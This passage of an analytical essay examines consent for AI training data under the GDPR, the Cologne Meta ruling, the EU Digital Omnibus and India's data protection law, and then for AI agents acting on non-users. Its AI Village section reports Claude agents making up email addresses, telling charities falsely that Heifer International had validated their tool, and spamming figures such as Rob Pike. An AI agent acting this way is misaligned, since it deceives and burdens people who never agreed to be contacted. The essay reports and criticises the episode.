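- It limits the model's tendency to memorise and repeat its training data, and restricts harmful outputs.
- It makes it easier for people to exercise their rights, and names its sources in a public privacy policy.

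The requirement that people made the material public themselves is very hard to meet. If the woman who wrote about her divorce mentioned that her husband was depressed, he didn't make that public himself. Forums about marriage, illness or work are full of details about people who didn't post them. A developer that scrapes these forums can't claim to be doing what the company in the example does, though it may still pass the test on other grounds.

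The balancing test adds some of what the argument from impracticality was missing. It covers how much harm the act does, whether people would expect it, and what they get in place of consent, but not whether they would agree. The developer also applies the test to its own conduct, at least until a regulator or court reviews the result.

### Informing people one by one

A company that gets someone's data from another source normally has to tell that person. Article 14(5)(b) of the GDPR makes an exception where this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. This is an argument from impracticality, because the difficulty of fulfilling the duty is the reason for lifting it. The company must take other measures instead, which always include publishing the information it would have given the person.

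To decide whether the effort of informing people is disproportionate, the company compares it with how not being told would affect them. The EDPB says the company should consider how many people are involved, how old the data is and what safeguards it has adopted. The regulators add that companies shouldn't rely on this exception routinely unless they are working on archives, research or statistics.

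| | Old public posts | Closed group |
|---|---|---|
| People | Thousands or millions | 5,000 |
| Age of the data | Up to 20 years | Two years |
| Identifying details | No direct identifiers | Full names, email addresses and participant numbers |
| Purpose | Training an AI model | Fine-tuning a language model on a group's jargon |
| Must the company inform people individually? | No | Yes |

The two cases differ in almost every way, so they don't settle a case in between. Suppose the divorce forum has 300,000 members who write under pseudonyms, and a developer scrapes only the last two years of posts. The number of members supports the exception, but the posts are too recent to support it, and the forum could message all of its members.

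Whether the developer has a way to contact people should matter more here than how many people there are. Once a forum can message its members, reaching 300,000 of them takes little more work than reaching 5,000. The developer would need the forum's help, but it can ask, and it would learn something from a refusal too.

In the example of the old posts, the developer also leaves out pages that identify people directly, which protects those people but makes them harder to contact. The GDPR does not require companies to collect extra information just to find out whom to notify. This is sensible for the same reason that a hospital shouldn't put names back on anonymous records to send out consent forms.

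The closed group shows that legitimate interest does not depend on consent being impractical to obtain. The developer has everyone's email address and has to write to all 5,000 people anyway, so it could ask for their consent in the same message. The EDPB requires the developer only to inform them. If it passes the three-step test, it can go ahead without their consent.

Members have a right to object under Article 21, but an objection is weaker than a refusal of consent. A member can refuse consent without giving a reason, but to object she has to cite her particular situation, and the company can continue using her data if it shows compelling grounds that override her interests. Some developers offer an unconditional opt-out as an extra safeguard.

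### Sensitive data that nobody meant to collect

Article 9 of the GDPR gives special protection to data about health, ethnic origin, political opinions, sexual orientation and a few other subjects. Using this data is illegal unless a listed exception applies, and legitimate interest isn't one of them. The exceptions include explicit consent and data that the person has clearly made public themselves. The second may cover what someone wrote about their own health, but not what they wrote about their spouse's.

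The EU's Court of Justice treats information as health data if someone could work out a person's condition from it. In 2023 it also held that if a company collects a mixed dataset as a whole and can't separate the parts, a single piece of sensitive data makes it illegal to use the dataset unless an exception applies. If courts applied these rulings literally, training on web text would be nearly impossible, because one sentence about a person's depression could rule out a dataset of a billion posts.

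The regulators look for a way around Article 9's ban in a 2019 judgment about people who wanted Google to remove links to pages about them. The Court of Justice refused to exempt search engines from Article 9, but held that the ban applies to them only within their "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". In practice, this meant checking a link after somebody complained about it.

The EDPB thinks the same reasoning may apply to scraping if the developer proves, in each case, that it meets several conditions. Its activity must resemble a search engine's in relevant ways. It must have collected the sensitive data only incidentally, despite trying to avoid it, and it must have been difficult or impossible to tell in advance what the dataset contained. The developer must also do whatever it can to keep the data from spreading, including filtering before collection, deleting sensitive data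 as soon as anyone finds it, testing whether people can extract it from the model, and monitoring the model's output.

Language models and search engines both process huge numbers of pages that other people wrote. After a complaint, Google can quickly remove a link, and the page stays under its publisher's control. A developer can delete the husband's details from its dataset, but not easily from a model it has already trained, so the regulators settle for filters on the output and hope for better removal methods later. The court's solution was acceptable for search engines because of how they can respond to complaints, and the comparison with language models is weakest there.

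It is reasonable not to demand the impossible of developers, but limiting their duty to what they can do also lets a company collect more data than it can check and then say that checking was beyond its ability. The regulators' best protection against this is the requirement that developers keep up with the state of the art, so a developer's own lack of preparation doesn't lower the standard.

### The Cologne ruling on Meta

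The best-known court decision on these questions concerns Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Meta first planned to train its AI on European users' public posts in June 2024. It postponed this after the Irish regulator, which supervises the company in the EU, and others raised concerns. In September the regulator asked the EDPB for an opinion, which came in December. Meta then added safeguards, and the regulator let the training go ahead but told the company to report on how well the safeguards worked.

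In May 2025, the German consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne to block Meta's planned AI training on users' posts. The court refused. It accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest in building an assistant adapted to regional customs, then considered whether Meta needed the posts to do so.

The association had proposed that Meta use less intrusive methods, such as training on anonymous or synthetic data, or only on people's conversations with its AI. It also argued that Meta had to justify every item of data. The judges agreed that the burden of proof was on Meta, but held that in urgent proceedings the company only had to show that its account was more likely true than not. They found no reliable alternative. They added that because the EDPB had accepted legitimate interest as a possible ground for training AI, courts must not impose demands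 that nobody could meet.

The court divided the posts by date when it weighed the interests. Anyone who posted publicly after 26 June 2024 should have expected Meta to use the post, because Meta had announced its plans by then. People who posted earlier had no reason to expect it, and the court didn't hold the industry's habit of scraping against them. It still allowed Meta to use the older posts, because users had about six weeks to object or make their posts private.

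Users had no reasonable expectation that their older posts would be used to train AI, so the right to object had to make up for that. It could not protect people like the husband, who appear in someone else's posts. The judges acknowledged that only the account holder can withdraw such a post, and that nobody can object on behalf of the accounts of schools or nurseries. They still found for Meta, partly because the company had removed some identifying details and a single mention of a person is unlikely to resurface from such a large dataset.

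The court did appeal to impracticality on the hardest part of the case, which was sensitive data about these people. It said that anonymising such large datasets isn't feasible and that consent can often hardly be obtained with reasonable effort. Relying on the search engine case, it held that when a company has not set out to collect sensitive data, the ban on processing it applies only after the person it describes asks for removal. To ask, the husband would first have to find out that his wife's post existed and that Meta was using it. The court was unsure enough to say that the Court of Justice might have to consider the point in full proceedings.

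The court's point about the difficulty of getting consent applies to the husband, but not to the users. Meta sent them emails and in-app notifications explaining how to object, and could have asked for their consent in the same email. The practical difference is that people who don't answer are included under Meta's arrangement, but would have been left out if Meta had needed their consent.

Meta's stated aim was to teach the model regional customs, which may not require everyone's posts. Meta could reply that too few people would have agreed, and that may be true. But if 20 million people had received the email and 5% had agreed, Meta would have had posts from a million volunteers. They might not have been typical users, and a court could have asked for evidence on whether this would have made the model worse at learning those customs.

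The judges also gave Meta's interest extra weight because the EU's AI Act aims to make Europe a leader in AI. This is one of the weaker parts of the judgment, because the passage they quote is about leadership in "secure, trustworthy and ethical" AI, and they had already noted that the AI Act generally leaves the GDPR unchanged.

Lawyers at Freshfields (2025) called the dismissal convincing. But the court decided quickly and on limited evidence, and heise online's *Urgent decision* points out that the parties could still bring full proceedings. The ruling is also a poor precedent for scrapers. The judges thought scraping would be considerably more intrusive than what Meta was doing, because Meta's safeguards would not work for people who had no account with Meta.

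### The critics and the developers' reply

EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objects to the whole approach in *The EDPB’s Rorschach Test* (2025), by Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal. She argues that the 2024 opinion was so ambiguous that everyone could see what they wanted in it. She says the regulators' focus on legitimate interest weakened the requirement for explicit consent and made it easier for companies to train on people's information without permission. She also complains that the process was rushed and the group consulted was unbalanced.

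Part of this criticism overstates what the GDPR requires, because the regulation never required consent for every use of ordinary personal data. The criticism is much stronger on moral grounds. A law can offer consent and legitimate interest as alternatives, but a person who wants to decide what happens to her own writing loses some control over it when a company chooses the one that doesn't involve asking her.

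Developers reply that they have no real alternative. In Cologne, Meta argued that nothing less intrusive would work as well and that its safeguards reduced the intrusion enough to justify it. Developers can also say that relying on legitimate interest requires more of them than obtaining consent would. They have to limit what they collect and explain why their interest prevails, whereas a company with a signed consent form may think its work is done.

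The first reply is convincing for anonymous text from across the web, but much less so for a company's own users. The second is reasonable but depends on somebody checking. Safeguards are needed even with consent, since a company that asks people still has to follow the GDPR's rules on collecting no more data than it needs.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes as an attempt to cut companies' compliance costs. One article of the proposal would write the developers' position into the GDPR by stating that companies can develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest.

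Governments have changed their minds about this article. Agence Europe (2026) reported that the EDPB and the EU's own data protection supervisor supported it in February, provided that it came with safeguards, but that the member states rejected it in an April draft. It was back by late May, according to *AI systems may rely on ‘legitimate interest,’ EU simplification package draft says* (Tar and Newman, 2026). The member states adopted their position on 21 October with the article included. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026).

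None of this is law as of December 2026. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and must then negotiate with the member states. A joint draft from two of its committees in June largely kept the GDPR's existing safeguards for people's rights, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

The privacy group noyb's *AI* (2026) calls the member states' text "digital expropriation" and says it would make almost any use of personal data for AI automatically lawful. *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, reads the text more narrowly. It says the balancing test stays, because it is part of legitimate interest, and people keep their right to object.

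The narrower reading fits the text better, because the conditions of legitimate interest still apply when an article refers to it. But noyb is right that the safeguards the member states added mostly repeat duties companies already have. Explicit approval of AI in the GDPR could also influence how regulators and courts weigh the competing interests, just as the AI Act's aims influenced the judges in Cologne.

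KIberblick reports that the text would also allow sensitive data to remain in a training set, but only incidentally. A company that found such data would have to delete it or, if that were technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from others. This resembles what the EDPB took from the search engine case, but developers would no longer have to show that they are like a search engine.

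### India's closed list

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 starts from consent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) discusses the rules on consent in Section 6 of the Act and the "legitimate uses" in Section 7. These uses are a fixed list that includes medical emergencies, epidemics, disasters, court orders, some state functions, and employment. The Act has no general ground like legitimate interest, which a company could use by arguing that its interests outweigh other people's.

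A company in India therefore can't rely on Section 7 just by proving that it couldn't ask for consent. The legislature has already listed the situations that justify acting without consent, and the list covers treating an unconscious patient but not developing a chatbot. Like an absolute requirement for consent, a fixed list is harder to abuse than a balancing test but less flexible. A useful and harmless project that nobody thought of in 2023 can't use personal data without consent unless it fits one of the Act's other exemptions, such as the one for research and statistics that aren't used to make decisions about a particular person.

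The Act doesn't apply to personal data that people have made public themselves, so it restricts scraping less than the list alone would. A developer that wants to use the divorce post has to weigh the woman's interests and let her object in Europe, but not in India, as long as the post was public. Her husband is better off in India, at least under the law as written. He didn't publish anything, so a developer would need his consent to use what she wrote about him, even if he would be hard to find.

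## Surveys, notice, opt-outs and payment as replacements for consent

A developer that lawfully trains on the divorce post without asking its author still owes her something, because she has an interest in what happens to her writing even if she is hard to reach. Asking for her consent would have told the developer what she wanted and let her decide. Developers and regulators have suggested several replacements for consent, but each achieves only part of this.

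### What people say they want

Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, surveyed 212 members of the public and 76 AI practitioners from academia and industry. They asked whether companies should be able to train models on "publicly available data", such as social media posts and YouTube videos, "without explicit informed consent". Among the public, 90% were against this and 4% in favour, compared with 64% and 31% of practitioners.

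The paper treats these answers as views on copyrighted material, but the question did not mention copyright. Someone who answered no may have been thinking about privacy or who makes money from the result.

The sample is also a weak basis for a precise figure. Loakman and Lin recruited people in 2025 through university email lists, social media and a website where people exchange surveys. Most respondents lived in Europe, and 30% of the public group worked in technology outside AI. Respondents were volunteers who may have answered because they already disliked AI, so the margin of error for a random sample of 212, about four percentage points, doesn't apply. Still, the true figure would have to be very different from the survey's for a developer to say that nearly everyone accepts training without consent.

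The survey does not show that 90% of people would refuse if a developer asked them, because a person can insist on being asked and then say yes. What people do also depends on how the choice is presented. Far more of the Australian parents shared their children's records under an opt-out than under an opt-in.

The gap between practitioners and the public may matter more than either figure. When a developer considers whether writers would mind, its practitioners make that judgment, and in this survey practitioners were about eight times as likely as the public to approve of training without consent. Loakman and Lin suggest that practitioners may find licensing burdensome and may gain pay or promotion from faster development. A developer should therefore not rely on its staff's sense of what people would accept.

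### Predicting one person's answer

Suppose a much better survey found that 90% of writers would agree to AI training on their work. If the developer then used every writer's work, it would override the other 10%, whom the survey doesn't identify. Among ten million writers, that would be a million people.

The developer might try to do better by predicting each writer's answer from her old posts. Suppose a program correctly flags eight of the ten objectors and wrongly flags nine willing writers. If the developer leaves out all 17, it still has the work of 83 people, only two of whom would have refused. This is a large improvement, and it excludes only nine willing writers.

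But the program has to read each person's posts and guess her attitudes, much as the Zurich researchers did on Reddit. Someone who objects to a company using her writing will probably object to this too. Guessing from the type of website is less accurate but far less intrusive. Even if the program predicted her answer perfectly, she would not have made the decision herself.

### Public notice

When a developer publishes a notice instead of informing people individually, the EDPB recommends that the notice include a searchable list of the pages scraped and the dates of collection. The woman could search the list for the forum to find out whether the developer had copied it. However, she would already have to suspect the copying and know which company to check, and she would have to repeat the search for every other developer.

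Even people who use AI products often don't know what happens to their data. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, surveyed 906 British adults who used chatbots at least once a week. In the summer of 2024, 53.8% did not know that companies could use their inputs to improve a model, and another 10.5% believed that companies did not do so. Awareness may have grown since then. But someone who has only written on a forum has less reason than these chatbot users to read an AI developer's privacy policy.

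Many people learn about training long after it began. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of complaints about AI on social media, quotes a user who had just discovered that an AI company had been training on their comments and posts for two years. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2025) notes that companies have been "quietly changing their terms of service" so they can train on more of the data they hold.

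Notice is more useful when people see it as they write. A forum could warn people above the reply box that AI developers may copy their posts, and the woman could consider that before describing her marriage. The warning would come too late for posts from ten years ago, and some people would see it and not ask for help at all.

### Opting out

An opt-out lets people act once they learn about the training. They have the GDPR's right to object, and they may also be able to join an advance opt-out list of the kind the EDPB suggests if they supply details that identify them on particular websites.

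This creates a problem for people who wrote under a pseudonym. To keep her post out of a model, the woman would have to tell an AI company which account on the divorce forum was hers. The forum could solve this by taking the requests itself and sending developers only a list of posts to leave out.

Some companies make the process harder still. Another user quoted in *Move Fast and Mend Things* complained that a platform wanted screenshots showing that its AI models had the user's personal information. Few people could provide such proof, because a model can learn from a message without repeating it. A company that has the messages can check its own records instead.

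The larger obstacle is that people don't know they can opt out. Of the chatbot users in Grosse and Ebert's survey, only 14.1% knew they could opt out of training, and 76.5% were unsure. Suppose 30 of every 100 users would prefer to be left out and are as likely as everyone else to know about the setting. About four will opt out, and 26 will stay in against their wishes. The company will see an opt-out rate of 4% and may conclude that 96% of its users are content. In practice, people who mind are more likely to look for the setting, so the error may be smaller, but the company can't tell by how much from the opt-out rate alone.

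Much the same happens with websites. *Who sets the consent signal?* covered more than 3.4 million sites in October 2026 and found that the share opting out of AI training ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. These rates depended heavily on defaults. Where a company that runs websites for others had switched the opt-out on in advance, 60% to 95% of its sites carried it, compared with at most 2.1% where owners had to switch it on themselves.

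So an opt-out rate, whether low or high, is poor evidence of what owners want. But a developer still has to treat silence as either permission or refusal, and wrongly assuming permission is the worse mistake. If a preset opt-out excludes a willing owner's text, the developer loses that text, but the owner can change the setting. About 1% of the shops on Shoptet, the platform behind most of the Czech and Slovak opt-outs, had changed theirs to permit every use. If the default permits use, an unwilling owner may not find out until after training, when the mistake is much harder to correct.

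Popular sites were also far more likely to opt out. Of the 131 German sites in the study that ranked among the world's 10,000 most popular, 31.3% had done so. The study did not measure why, but the difference means that a newspaper columnist's work is more likely to have this protection than a post on a small forum.

### Whether crawlers obey

Most websites opt out through robots.txt, which works only if crawler operators choose to follow it. In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) tested whether bots complied on a busy university website. Every two weeks they made the file's rules stricter, until it barred most bots from every page. Bots could still read robots.txt itself, so the researchers measured compliance as the share of a bot's requests that were for that file.

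| Bot | Company | Main purpose | Had the company promised to obey? | Compliance with the full ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | OpenAI | Collecting training data | Yes | 100% |
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | Collecting training data | Yes | 100% |
| Bytespider | ByteDance | Collecting training data | No | 2.8% |
| PerplexityBot | Perplexity | AI search | No | 20.2% |
| Applebot | Apple | AI search | Yes | 4.3% |

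Bots that collect training data complied 77% of the time on average. This figure comes from only one website in early 2025, and some of the violations may have come from impostors, since a bot can give a false name. Kim and colleagues found signs of such impersonation among bots that otherwise behaved well.

Known Agents' *The Agentic Web Index* reports much higher compliance, with bots following the rules 98.5% of the time across more than 5,000 websites. The company sells tools for monitoring bots and managing robots.txt. The two results may be compatible, because many robots.txt files forbid very little and are easy to obey. In the university experiment, average compliance across all kinds of bot fell from 62% when the file only required a 30-second wait between pages to 26% under the full ban. Someone who wants to keep her writing out of a model needs bots to comply with the full ban.

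A company can also decide that robots.txt doesn't apply to some of its bots. *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot* (Southern, 2026) reported that ChatGPT's page-fetching bot was reaching sites that had disallowed it. OpenAI's bot for this purpose had complied fully in the university experiment a year earlier. Fetching a page to answer a user's question is different from training on it, but a website owner can't control how a company distinguishes the two.

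Even if every crawler obeyed opt-outs, some content would still be used against its owner's wishes, because owners usually have to list crawlers by name. In *Who sets the consent signal?*, between 20% and 42% of the sites that opted out this way, depending on the country, named only one operator's crawlers. Many also failed to block Common Crawl, whose copies of the web are a major source of training data. A site can therefore block OpenAI's crawler and still be used to train another company's model. *Apertus* avoided this by treating a block on any one of the popular AI crawlers as a refusal. This is the better reading, since an owner who names one AI company has probably never heard of most of the others.

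Refusing can also harm a site. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a new permissions system, reports that more than a third of the crawler traffic it could classify came from bots with mixed uses, so a site that blocks training may also disappear from search results. A small shop that depends on search has little real choice. Because agreement has to be free, the shop's failure to block crawlers doesn't show that its owner agreed to training.

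### Objecting after training

Training changes billions of numbers inside a model, and each document slightly affects many of them, so the developer can't delete the woman's post from one place. To be sure of removing its influence, the developer would have to retrain the model without it. Filtering the output may prevent the worst harm, but the developer still benefits from what she wrote.

Researchers are working on "machine unlearning", which aims to remove the influence of particular data without retraining the whole model. Pistilli and Trevelin discuss one method, called SISA, that splits the training data into parts. Suppose a developer makes 20 equal parts, trains a separate model on each, and combines their answers. If one person objects, the developer retrains only the model that used her text, which is about a twentieth of the work. But if 20 people object and their posts are scattered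 at random, the developer will have to retrain about 13 models, and with 100 objections, nearly all of them. Each model also learns from only a twentieth of the text, which is a serious drawback for a language model.

The French data protection authority, CNIL, recommends that developers who still have their training data retrain periodically to honour people's requests, unless this would be disproportionate. Pistilli and Trevelin doubt this is realistic, because retraining is expensive and may not remove everything. Their objection is strongest for small developers and for models that nobody plans to replace. A company that regularly trains new models from scratch can leave out the text of everyone who has objected since the last model, at little extra cost.

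The old model would remain in use in the meantime, though, and if the developer has published it for anyone to download, nobody can recall the copies. An objection made the day before training begins is therefore far more effective than one made the day after. Training usually follows months of preparation, so a developer can announce its sources and take objections during that time. A developer that waits until the model is ready to offer an opt-out makes it much weaker for no good reason.

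### Payment

Paying people can address the complaint that the developer keeps all the gains, but it does not restore their chance to refuse. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 per book, to settle *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a class action by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

The settlement is a poor model for paying everyone whose work trained an AI system. Anthropic was paying for the pirated copies. The judge had already ruled that training on the books was fair use, an exception in American copyright law, so the case did not establish a price for training. The payments also went only to holders of registered copyrights, and hardly anyone registers the copyright in a forum post.

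Payment works better when people can negotiate beforehand. Pistilli and Trevelin describe agreements between SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, and the synthetic-voice companies Replica Studios and Narrativ. Actors can choose whether to take part and have some say over how the companies use their voices, although it is unclear how much this will protect them. The union can bargain for people who would have little power alone, and each actor's contribution is easy to identify.

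Neither is true of most web text. Some health data schemes do pay individuals. Datavant, for example, lets patients opt in and pays them when their information contributes to research. Pistilli and Trevelin point out that such schemes have not scaled to the huge datasets behind general-purpose models, where isolating one person's contribution is nearly impossible. The payments would also be tiny. If a developer set aside $1 billion for 200 million writers, each would get $5 before administrative costs.

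To send the woman $5, a developer that relies on impracticality would have to find out who she is and how to reach her, which it said it could not do. If it can pay her, it could probably have asked for her consent. Individual payment is therefore hardest to arrange when the excuse for not asking is most convincing.

Websites are much easier to find than individual writers, so a developer can pay the sites instead. *terms.txt* proposes a standard way for sites to set terms for automated visitors, including compensation. It argues that sites need a licensing system, and that robots.txt only states a preference. Paying the site could work well for a newspaper that pays its journalists. On a forum, however, the owner would receive money for posts that other people wrote, and would have a reason to let more crawlers in. The arrangement would be fairer if members could vote on whether to sell,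 or if the money went to something they all use.

### When consent would be poorly informed

It may be a mistake to judge these replacements against an ideal form of consent that people almost never give. Pistilli and Trevelin also point out that developers often can't explain why a model produces a particular output, and that most people would not understand a full technical description.

One example is voice assistants, whose users agreed to recordings that would improve the service. Years later, they found out that human contractors had been listening to the recordings, including intimate conversations recorded by accident. The problem was mainly that the companies failed to disclose something they knew, rather than that no one could have foreseen it. A better consent form would have helped, though many people would not have read it.

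Messages raise a further difficulty because they involve at least two people. Knodel and colleagues studied AI assistants in messaging services with end-to-end encryption, which prevents even the company that runs the service from reading what people send. If one person turns on an assistant in a conversation, it may also process what her friends wrote. Knodel and colleagues recommend that such assistants stay off until users choose them, and list consent within groups among the problems that companies need to consider. They also conclude that using encrypted messages to train a shared model is incompatible with end-to-end encryption. A rule against such training protects the friends too, whether or not anyone asked for their consent.

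Suppose one company gets every writer to click "I agree" before it trains a model on their personal posts, which it leaves unaltered. Another company asks nobody, but it removes names, deletes repeated passages that a model is likely to memorise, and accepts objections for three months before training. The second company's model is less likely to reveal a writer's story with her name attached, so if she would have clicked without reading, the second company has protected her better.

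This is a strong argument for safeguards, but it concerns harm more than control. The illustrator who campaigns against image generators mainly objects to contributing to them, rather than to what a model might reveal about her. Removing her name from her drawings does not address that objection.

People also need less information to refuse than to agree. The woman doesn't have to understand how a language model works to know that she doesn't want her divorce used to build one. If nobody can be well informed about AI training, that casts doubt on any consent people give, but it doesn't justify ignoring a refusal. A company with its own users can also protect them in both ways, by removing names from their posts and asking their permission first.

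## AI agents acting on people who are not their users

People who use AI agents can seldom say that they do not know whom their agents affect, because an agent usually needs a name or an address to act at all. The recruiter's agent, for example, could not have written to the chemist without her email address. A developer that scrapes a forum, by contrast, can often say that it does not know who wrote the posts.

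Agents affect non-users when they read shared channels, write to strangers, change shared records such as calendars, publish material about people, or record whoever is in the room. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of assistants that serve one person but involve others, and describes a "single-user assumption" behind these systems. Chat software typically has one slot for "the user", and the assistant's memory and permissions belong to that person. If such an assistant has a microphone, it may treat a guest's words as an instruction from its owner.

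The review can't show how often this causes trouble. It excluded 65 papers because they described no clear consequence for anyone, so every remaining study contained some kind of problem.

### Permission from one person only

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own machines and connect to their email, calendar and messaging accounts. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw*, describe a problem they call asymmetric consent. One person decides to switch the agent on, but its actions also affect many people who had no say. In their example, an employee connects the agent to a team's shared workspace and asks it to summarise discussions and draft follow-up messages. Their teammates may not know that software is collecting their comments and working habits.

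Jin and colleagues distinguish configuration boundaries from consent boundaries. The agent's settings determine which channels it can open, and the employee may choose those settings without breaking any rule. But the settings don't show what the other people in those channels have agreed to.

The employee could already read everything in the workspace and summarise a discussion herself, so it seems reasonable for her to have software write a single summary without anyone's permission. But colleagues who accept that she reads their messages haven't accepted a lasting record that combines those messages with calendars and files. OpenClaw keeps a memory between tasks, and combining these sources can reveal how two people get on, or what hours someone really works, even if nobody wrote that down.

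Jin and colleagues would limit the agent's access to what each task needs. If a user wants a reply to one email, the agent would start with that message and its thread, and would need approval to open anything else. This protects the user's colleagues without anyone having to ask them, although the approval still comes from the user.

### Whether the agent could have asked

Whether asking is practicable depends on what the agent is about to do.

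| What the agent does | Can it identify the people affected? | Can it reach them beforehand? | Would asking defeat the purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads a shared channel | Yes, from the list of members | Yes, in the channel itself | No |
| Writes to a stranger | Yes | Only by writing to her | No, but the request is itself a message |
| Changes a shared record | Usually, from the record or its history | Usually | No |
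| Publishes something about a person | Yes | Usually | Sometimes, if the aim is to expose wrongdoing |
| Records people nearby | In a meeting, yes; in the street, rarely | In a meeting, yes; in the street, only by stopping them | Only if the aim is to catch them unawares |

In most of these cases the agent can ask, but asking interrupts the task. Suppose a manager tells an agent to move a meeting of six people. The agent could change all six calendars in a few seconds, or it could message the other five people and wait until the afternoon for their answers. The wait is a nuisance for the manager, who delegated the job to stop thinking about it, but it causes little other trouble because the agent can do other work in the meantime. Under the standard SACHRP proposed for research, a delay like this would not be enough to make asking impracticable.

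Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, warn that people who face constant requests for approval start to approve them without thinking. They recommend stopping the agent before acts that are hard to reverse or that affect people other than the user. If an agent moves a meeting and a colleague can easily move it back, telling her about the change may be enough, but it should ask before cancelling her flight.

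Publishing to expose wrongdoing is different, since a person with something to hide will refuse consent. A newspaper doesn't need a corrupt mayor's consent to report on him. The report is justified because the public should know about the corruption, not because the mayor is hard to reach, and a good reporter will still call him for comment.

The argument from impracticality is most plausible for recording people in the street. A man wearing camera glasses can't ask every passer-by for consent, and an AI agent that tried to identify them would have to recognise their faces, which is more intrusive than recording them. But he can switch the camera off. The difficulty of asking doesn't settle whether he may leave it on, which depends on what he does with the recording.

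### The AI Village emails

The non-profit Sage runs AI Village, a public experiment in which AI agents with their own computers and email accounts pursue goals that the organisers set. In October 2025 the organisers told the agents to reduce global poverty as much as they could, and in November to create a popular puzzle game, according to AI Digest, the project's website.

To publicize both projects, four versions of Anthropic's Claude tried to send some 300 emails to charities and games journalists over about two weeks. AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports that the agents had made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone. Most of the 300 contained false statements. For example, the charity Heifer International had declined to use the agents' tool for checking whether people qualify for benefits, but the agents then told other charities that Heifer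 had validated the tool and was using it around the world.

That December the organisers told the agents to do as many random acts of kindness as they could in a week. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025) reproduces the instructions, which counted an act only if the agents got confirmation that the recipient appreciated it. This came close to requiring consent, but the confirmation came after the act, when it was too late to decline. In practice the agents mostly confirmed that their emails had been sent. By Christmas Day they had counted 157 acts, according to an AI-written summary that may contain errors. The summary mentions one warm reply, from the owner of a chair-caning business.

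One of the emails went to Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, worked out that Claude Opus 4.5 had found Pike's address in the technical record of a change to Go's code. Such records can show a programmer's email address even if it isn't on their public profile, and leaving it off the profile is a mild sign that they don't want strangers to use it.

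Pike replied publicly, with several obscenities, that he couldn't remember when he had last been so angry. Guido van Rossum, who created Python, wrote back "Stop". Another programmer, Dan Abramov, asked the agent to tell the whole village that spamming people was not a kindness.

Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the project, replied to Willison that the agents had not emailed many people until recently. He said the organisers had given them email accounts to see how well agents perform real tasks that require interacting with the world, such as running a shop. He thought the emails had wasted very little time, but conceded that the organisers should probably have changed the agents' instructions in the autumn. In *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent’s Unsolicited ‘Act of Kindness’*, Hawking quotes Binksmith's view that observing how agents pursue open-ended goals is "generally valuable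 and important".

This defence rests on the value of the research and the small size of the harm. Binksmith did not argue that obtaining consent was impractical, and that argument would have been hard to make. The organisers could have recruited volunteers willing to hear from agents. They could also have held back each email and studied what the agent had tried to send, which would have revealed just as much about its choice of recipient.

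On 26 December the organisers banned unsolicited emails, and about half an hour later they banned comments and code contributions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Willison first thought they should have taken away the email accounts instead. He then realised that an agent with a web browser could open a new account elsewhere, so the organisers had to give it instructions as well.

The organisers later replaced the ban with an approval system. Binksmith explains in *How the AI Village works* that an agent that wants to contact a person must now submit the recipient and content of its message to the organisers, who approve it only if it would bring the recipient "substantial value". They introduced this rule because agents often overestimated the value of their messages or didn't consider it. The system meets Willison's main demand, that a human should decide whether to take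 up a stranger's time. It is a little like an ethics committee, except that the people who judge the messages also run the experiment.

### Emails from strangers

Famous programmers often receive emails from strangers, and hardly anyone thinks a fan needs permission to send a thank-you note. A note that is harmless when a person sends it may also seem harmless when an AI agent does.

This is right for a single note, which the recipient can read in a minute and delete. But a fan can send only as many notes as she has time to write, and agents have no such limit. If each of the 157 acts took its recipient two minutes, the whole campaign used about five hours of other people's time, so Binksmith was right that the total was small. But the agents chose some of the best-known people in computing, and if a thousand projects ran the same experiment, each of those people might get a thousand notes.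 Asterisk's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* reports that AI Village alone has grown from four agents running for two hours a day to 27 running for eight, which is 27 times as much agent activity per day.

Unlike the comments in the Zurich experiment, the email to Pike said it came from an AI system, so he didn't mistake it for a person's gratitude. People also need to know who is responsible for a message. The email carried Claude's name, and Willison saw comments from people who were angry with Anthropic, which had nothing to do with the experiment. *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, published by the security expert Bruce Schneier in September 2026, includes a message from an agent that had 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10. Its rules prohibited it from claiming to be human or borrowing its operator's identity. An agent could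 follow both rules without giving the recipient anyone to complain to.

People who compare AI agents with ordinary correspondents have a good case for letting an agent send someone a single honest message without consent, if the message identifies who is behind it. They are arguing that such a message does not need consent, so it does not matter whether getting consent was practical. The comparison does not justify an agent sending false claims to hundreds of charities, because people may not do that either.

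### When asking is itself contact

An agent that needed consent before writing to a stranger could never write to one, because asking for consent would itself require writing to them. Taken literally, that rule would also prevent people from introducing themselves to strangers.

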